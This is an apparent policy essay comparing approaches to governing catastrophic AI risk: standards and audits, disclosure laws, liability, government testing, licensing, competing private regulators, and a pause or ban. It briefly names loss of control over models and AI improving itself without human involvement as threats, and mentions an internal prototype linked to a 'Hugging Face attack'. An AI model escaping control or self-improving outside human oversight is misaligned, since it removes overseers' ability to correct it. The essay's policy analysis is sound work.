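Early criteria can last long after people know they are wrong. Genus and Stirling give the example of Robert Kehoe, the main authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Kehoe dominated the field, so few others could correct him. AI safety testing is also a small field, and developers employ or fund many of the people in it.

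To meet the criteria, companies then buy software, train staff and write contracts that cite a standard by its number. Auditors get accredited for it, and other governments copy it, as New York and Illinois did with much of SB 53. By that point, a government that wanted to fix an error would face complaints from those who had paid to comply. Singer and colleagues expect California's first decisions, such as which companies to cover and how detailed frameworks must be, to shape the state's management of AI risk for years.

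The first auditors also have an advantage, because a replacement would have to learn about the developer from scratch. Nearly all the large platforms in the EU kept their first auditor for the second round of audits. If one or two firms get all the early contracts in Illinois, legislators may later find it hard to require rotation or random assignment, because no other firm will have the experience.

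Collingridge recommended decisions that are cheap to correct. According to Genus and Stirling, this means keeping several options open, choosing those with low fixed costs when the cost of a mistake is unknown, and continually looking for errors. A government could do this by giving auditors short licences, paying for at least two teams to learn about each developer, and avoiding exclusive contracts. These measures would cost more at first, just as a company pays more to keep a second supplier.

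Some duties are safe to fix now because almost any later regulatory system would need them. Lawmakers can require developers to keep test records and the model versions they tested, and to report incidents in a common format. They can also give auditors a legal right of access. The main loss if these rules prove too strict is some storage and staff time, whereas evidence may be gone if lawmakers wait, as METR found when it could not test the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

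States can set pass marks later, provided that developers keep records. Suppose a state accepts a developer's limit of 90% on its virology test in 2028 and learns a year later that a score of 80% is already dangerous. If the developer has kept its test results and the models, an auditor can quickly identify which models on sale should have had stronger filters.

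## How does compliance compare with other ways of reducing AI risk?

The case for using standards to make AI safer predates all laws on frontier developers. In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) argued that international standards could spread safe practices and help competing developers and states trust one another. *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety*, by O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, describes a two-step plan for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change society profoundly. Experts identify the measures that make a catastrophic failure less likely, and governments or others then make sure that the leading developers adopt them.

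### Five steps and their assumptions

Written out in full, this theory of change has five steps:

1. Researchers and developers find practices that make serious harm less likely. This assumes that such practices exist and will also work on the next, more capable model.
2. A standards body or agency turns the practices into written requirements. A written rule has to capture what makes the practice work, and it has to come out before it is obsolete.
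3. Auditors and authorities notice when a developer departs from the rule. They need access, skill and a reason to report what they find.
4. Penalties or lost sales persuade the developer to comply, which works only if breaking the rule costs more than following it.
5. Rivals and other countries adopt the same rules. Otherwise a careful developer may simply lose ground to a careless one.

A weak step limits how much improving the others can help. Suppose each step has an 80% chance of working, a figure chosen only for illustration. The chance that all five work is then about 33%, and better auditors who raise step 3 to 95% increase it to 39%. But if nobody really knows how to keep a very capable model under control, step 1 might have only a 20% chance. The overall chance is then 8%, and the same improvement in auditing raises it to 10%.

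In practice, steps can also partly succeed, and a company that follows a mediocre rule may still be safer than one that follows none. But the arithmetic shows why compliance is better suited to reducing bias in hiring software than to preventing loss of control over a model. For loss of control, the first step is probably the weakest, and auditing cannot make up for that.

O'Keefe and colleagues hoped that research would eventually produce training and testing methods reliable and clear enough to write into law. They wanted a standards body ready by then because building one takes years. Their ideal body would update its standards very quickly, publish them for free, and forbid developers to conclude that a system is safe just because it meets every requirement. They admitted that standard-setting is slow, gives industry a lot of influence and favours uniform rules over experiments. They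 mainly argued that governments would rely on private standards anyway, so people worried about catastrophe should help to write them.

### How would the rules spread?

Cihon distinguishes standards that companies follow out of self-interest from standards that someone has to enforce. Laptop makers follow the Wi-Fi standard without being inspected because their laptops couldn't connect to Wi-Fi networks otherwise. But a factory can save money by ignoring a pollution standard, while its neighbours are harmed by the smoke. Most rules against catastrophic AI risk are like the pollution standard and need enforcement, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

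Companies will still spend a lot on such standards if they get something in return. According to Cihon, organisations in 171 countries held more than 360,000 certificates for the environmental management standard ISO 14001 by 2017, although certification could cost over $100,000 per facility. They wanted a better reputation, particularly with regulators. Cihon adds that the standard has not solved the larger environmental problems, and expects AI standards to be an incomplete solution too.

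Trade law can spread standards between countries. A World Trade Organization agreement requires members to base their product rules on international standards where suitable ones exist. But it allows exceptions for urgent safety or security problems, and members have resolved few disputes under it. The agreement covers only products and the processes used to make them, so it would not apply to a rule about how a laboratory does basic research.

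Large companies may be more effective at spreading regulation. After the United States restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, DuPont lobbied for a global ban so that its foreign competitors would face the same limits. An AI developer that has to pay for audits in Illinois has a similar reason to want audits required everywhere.

A comment on *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety*, by O'Keefe and colleagues, raises a more serious limit. The comment, evidently by Cihon, says that standards usually spread good practice from the most advanced companies to the rest, and don't easily influence the most advanced companies, which matter most for catastrophic risk. Another objection to the post was that standards could slow the most responsible developers and let one that ignores them win the race. This is a strong argument against relying on voluntary standards. Compulsory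 standards would address the problem domestically, but not for developers in countries without them.

Anthropic's founders had another idea for the fifth step, the "Race to the Top", which Amodei (2026) describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A company shows that a safety practice is possible, and competition makes others copy it. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. By November 2026 he wanted laws as well, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk.

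### Telling the public, or paying the victims

Disclosure needs the fewest of the five steps. The state doesn't have to know which practices work, because developers choose their own and publish them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that Anthropic supported disclosure laws at first because nobody knew what form the risks would take. He thought detailed rules might have created paperwork and missed the real dangers. In June 2026 he judged that the risks had become clear enough for binding rules. Singer and colleagues likewise say that California's disclosure law should be only a first step.

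Disclosing a danger prevents harm only if a customer, journalist or official can react before the harm occurs. A developer could truthfully report that its model helps novices grow viruses and then release the model anyway.

Liability gives developers their own reason to reduce risk. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developers should pay for the harm their systems cause even if they took reasonable care. A company that expects to pay will look for the cheapest effective precautions, including ones that no standards committee has thought of, so legislators don't need to identify them in advance.

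Liability gives a developer too little incentive to prevent harm that exceeds what it can pay. Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, an expected harm of $1 billion. If the developer can pay at most $500 billion, its own expected cost is only $50 million. A precaution that costs $200 million and halves the risk would be worthwhile for society because it prevents $500 million of expected harm, but it would save the developer only $25 million.

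Weil's solution is to charge developers for the catastrophe that might have happened when the same carelessness causes a smaller accident. If that carelessness has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident, a court could add $9.5 billion in punitive damages for the accident, which would raise the developer's expected cost by the missing $950 million. But the court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never occurred. The award might also be unconstitutional, because the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be allowed. If the accident did $10 million of damage, this award would be 950 times the compensation.

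Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, so an insurer could stop a release by refusing to cover the model. But the largest losses would exceed the coverage and fall on the victims or the state. And if a catastrophe killed enough people or disabled the courts, lawsuits might be impossible. Liability therefore works well for common harms and near misses but poorly for the worst cases.

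### The government as tester

Government testers don't depend on the developer for their income. They may also know things that private evaluators cannot, such as classified details about weapons. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the agreements let CAISI evaluate models before public release and study them afterwards. CAISI can also evaluate models from developers that haven't signed an agreement, at least if the models are published, and it had already evaluated one from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

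The centre has depended heavily on politics. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. Axios reported that, shortly before the new agreements, a former Anthropic employee was pushed out as its director after four days. The director of a government tester can lose the job when the administration changes its mind, much as a private auditor can lose a client for reporting bad news.

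On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to write a framework for vetting frontier models within 60 days. Under the order, developers may submit models up to 30 days before public release, but the order states that this is not a compulsory licence or approval. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration would show the details only to companies that might take part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

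The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, but it could still publish which models it tests, which risks it tests for, and what happens after a bad result. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether the tests are strict or just a formality.

The government had more power than the word "voluntary" suggests. Forlini recounts that in June it placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on their security before they became available. Officials could therefore act much faster than any standards committee, but they used a law meant for another purpose, and the developer had no published safety criteria to meet.

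A test before release also misses models that stay inside the company, such as the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei's June essay compares frontier models to aircraft. An outside tester would examine each model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release. Anthropic's accompanying framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also proposes that governments and industry set standards for evaluators and make sure they have money and access. OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the main difference is that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release.

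In November Amodei went further. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists what he wants in a law:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, with disclosure of serious incidents
- compulsory testing by an agency or by organisations it licenses, and government power to block internal training and use as well as releases
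- evaluators with roughly the access of an employee inside every frontier company
- a "speed limit" to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement
- control over how fast capabilities advance across the industry

The speed limit could be a waiting period, which VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, put at 60 to 90 days. A developer that finished a much stronger model on 1 March could not use it to help build the next one until 30 April at the earliest. Its engineers could keep using the older model until then. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, so the legally required wait would be at least four times as long.

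The rule would be fairly simple to state but hard to check. Without a definition of "significantly greater capabilities", a company could make many small improvements and never trigger the wait. An auditor would also need the company's internal logs to find out which model wrote the code for its successor. The plan therefore depends on auditing and adds a public authority that can refuse.

A regulator with that power must decide whether a model is too dangerous, which requires much more knowledge than deciding whether a company kept its promises. Amodei recognises that regulators often lack information, and wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. But officials could still wrongly stop a useful medical model or approve a dangerous one, and they might be blamed more for a disaster than for a delay.

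Congress has not passed such a law. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the administration to veto whatever they passed.

### Would this protect the big companies?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets the state to write rules in its favour. VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks argues large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, but the rules would not work for the many small models that businesses customise for themselves.

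Fixed costs do fall harder on small developers. A $1 million audit equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue, but a fifth of a year's sales for a start-up that sells $5 million. Lawmakers can deal with this by exempting small developers, as the state laws and the FRONTIER Act do. Amodei's testing proposal in June also applied only to models above a computing threshold, which would presumably exclude most custom models.

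A threshold high enough to satisfy Sacks would exempt smaller models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about these models, especially ones that people can download and alter until few safeguards remain. Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm a small model can do, which may change as developers learn to get more out of less computing.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticizes Amodei's first call for a slowdown, in September, on different grounds. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slows down equally, the leader stays in front, so Karpf argues that a company in that position should not decide how fast the others may go.

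In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that critics had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture before. The waiting period partly answers that charge, since it would bind whichever company had the strongest model and give the others time to catch up, which would be an odd rule for a leader to seek purely out of self-interest. But who benefits will depend on details such as how officials measure capability and whether a follower has to wait too. Legislators don't need to settle Anthropic's motives. They can treat the plan as evidence that a leading developer considers these rules workable, and have people without a stake in the company write the thresholds.

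### Private regulators that compete

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed another way to find the missing knowledge in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them, and each developer would have to hire one. Unlike an auditor, a private regulator would write the detailed rules as well as check that developers follow them. It would also compete with other regulators to find methods that are cheaper or work better.

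Licensed private regulators could work well for hiring software. A legislature could cap the gap in selection rates between demographic groups, and the regulators could try different ways to keep their clients under the cap. The government could itself measure the gap and withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients exceeded the cap.

When catastrophes are rare, the government has much less evidence of how well a regulator works. Suppose developers under a lax regulator have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and developers under a strict one have a 0.2% chance. After five years, the lax regulator has a 90% chance of a clean record and the strict one a 99% chance. The government could not tell them apart by results, but developers would quickly learn which was cheaper and asked fewer questions. The pollution auditors in Gujarat show the risk of letting companies choose and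 pay the people who check them.

Amodei's June essay mentions regulatory markets as one way to organise testing. The FRONTIER Act's system of verification organisations is similar, since each organisation would need a licence and devise its own methods. The government would have to judge those methods directly, so it would need much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

### A pause or a ban

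People who want to stop development think that the first step of the compliance theory has failed. If nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe, a standard can't specify how to do it, and an audit can only confirm that the company followed an inadequate standard. Because a mistake might be impossible to correct, they think it is safer not to build the system until someone can show that it will stay under control.

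Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's November article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. One of the main objections, reflected in that headline, is that the list of traits would cover systems people already use. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

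That version of the ban would overlap with Amodei's speed limit, and its terms would be just as hard to define. Developers already use AI to speed up their work. If the law forbade only self-improvement "without human involvement", a company could have one engineer approve every change with little scrutiny and argue that the ban did not apply.

Amodei rejects a general pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. Supporters of a ban dispute the last claim, which matters most. If powerful AI can be built safely, a ban would needlessly delay cures for diseases, but if it can't, having a democracy build it first would offer little protection.

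His point about other countries is harder to answer. A national ban cannot stop a foreign developer, although it could slow one that copies American models or needs American chips. Amodei wants to combine domestic rules with export controls and better security, so that the United States can slow down without losing its lead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses limits on when AI above a given capability level may be developed in a country. The group previously planned to put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but now thinks it may be good to start with domestic regulation.

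A ban would also need inspectors to find large training runs, test whether a system had a forbidden trait, and check what companies did with their existing models. VandeHei and Allen report that in November OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, which came close to combining a ban with standards and audits. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold, so each limit would be a temporary ban that an assessment could lift.

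### The same tests for every approach

The first table compares how much the government has to know, how soon each approach can act, and how it copes with rare catastrophes.

| Approach | What the government must know | Speed | Rare catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards and audits | Which practices work, and how to check them | Years for a standard, weeks for agency guidance | Can require precautions in advance, but an auditor may be unable to show that they are enough |
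| Disclosure | What to ask for | Months | May give a warning, if someone acts on it |
| Liability and insurance | Little in advance; courts judge later | Deters at once, but cases take years | Weak once the damage exceeds what the developer and insurer can pay |
| Government testing | How to measure dangerous abilities | Weeks for each model | Can find known dangers before release, but may miss new ones and internal models |
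| Licensing | When a model is too dangerous | A new law, then weeks or months for each decision | Can prevent harm if the regulator judges correctly |
| Competing private regulators | Which outcomes to demand, and how to measure them | Slow to set up, then quick to adapt | Weak, because a clean record says little about the risk |
| Pause or ban | What to forbid, and how to detect it | Immediate once in force | Strongest, if everyone who could build the system obeys |

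Disclosure, liability and some forms of ban require the least knowledge in advance. Disclosure and liability leave the decision to the developer, while a ban removes it. Licensing requires the most knowledge, because officials have to weigh a particular model's dangers against its benefits, often within weeks.

The second table covers the effects on competition and on other countries, and who pays when the approach goes wrong.

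| Approach | Competition between developers | Reach across borders | Who bears the cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards and audits | Fixed costs favour large firms, unless small ones are exempt | Through trade, purchasing and multinational companies | The public if rules are too weak; developers and customers if they are too strict |
| Disclosure | Small costs; rivals may learn from what others publish | Anyone can read the documents, but only covered firms must publish | Mostly the public |
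| Liability and insurance | Careless firms pay more, but firms with few assets risk less | Depends on whether courts can reach the developer's assets | The developer up to its limit, then insurers, victims and the state |
| Government testing | If voluntary, firms that refuse can release sooner | Agencies can test foreign models that anyone can download | The public if testers miss a danger |
| Licensing | Can slow a race, but can also protect the leaders | Covers the domestic market; export controls go somewhat further | Developers and patients, for example, after a wrong refusal; the public after a wrong approval |
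| Competing private regulators | Developers may look for the most lenient regulator | One regulator could serve several countries that license it | The public, though the regulator may lose its licence |
| Pause or ban | Ends the race among those it binds and helps those it doesn't | Needs a treaty and inspections to work worldwide | Everyone who would have benefited from the AI |

No approach does well on every test, and the last column explains much of the political disagreement. A strict licence or a ban makes the public give up benefits it may never know about, such as getting a new drug three years sooner. Weak standards expose the public to a risk it cannot see until something goes wrong. People who think a catastrophe is unlikely will object more to strict licences and bans, while those who think it is likely will object more to weak standards.

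### Should an audit protect a developer in court?

Several of these approaches work better together. When a company discloses its promises, auditors can check whether it keeps them. Government testers can supply results that a private auditor could not get, and lawsuits can uncover documents that a company would not have published. Cihon notes that following a standard can protect a company in lawsuits and lower its insurance premiums, which gives companies a reason to follow standards even when they are voluntary.

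Audits conflict with liability when passing one gives developers so much legal protection that they do no more than the standard requires. Suppose a developer has passed its audit, and a further precaution would cost $20 million and prevent $50 million of expected harm. The developer will buy the precaution if it has to pay for the harm. But if passing the audit makes it immune from liability, it will save $20 million by doing nothing, and the victims will bear the $50 million.

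California considered offering legal protection in exchange for certification in SB 813. Under the first version, in 2025, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage. This defence would have attracted companies to a voluntary scheme without a new mandate. But the companies would have paid the certifiers and had a great deal to gain from their approval, so a lenient certifier could have sold them legal protection.

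Legislators removed the defence, so under the final law an audit is only one piece of evidence for a jury to weigh. The developer with the virology test could show that an auditor had confirmed its score, and a victim could reply that the test left out web search.

This is close to how American courts have long treated industry custom. In 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews had missed the weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but in the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932 the court held the owners responsible, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Frontier developers could easily be just as slow, since there are only a few of them and they help write the standards.

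California's compromise keeps most of the incentive to take further precautions, but gives companies less reason to volunteer for an audit. A legislature that wants every frontier developer audited can require it, as Illinois has done, and doesn't need to offer immunity in return. If it also wants to reward voluntary audits, it could limit punitive damages for audited firms while preserving victims' right to compensation. It should not extend this limit to a company that hid information from its auditor.
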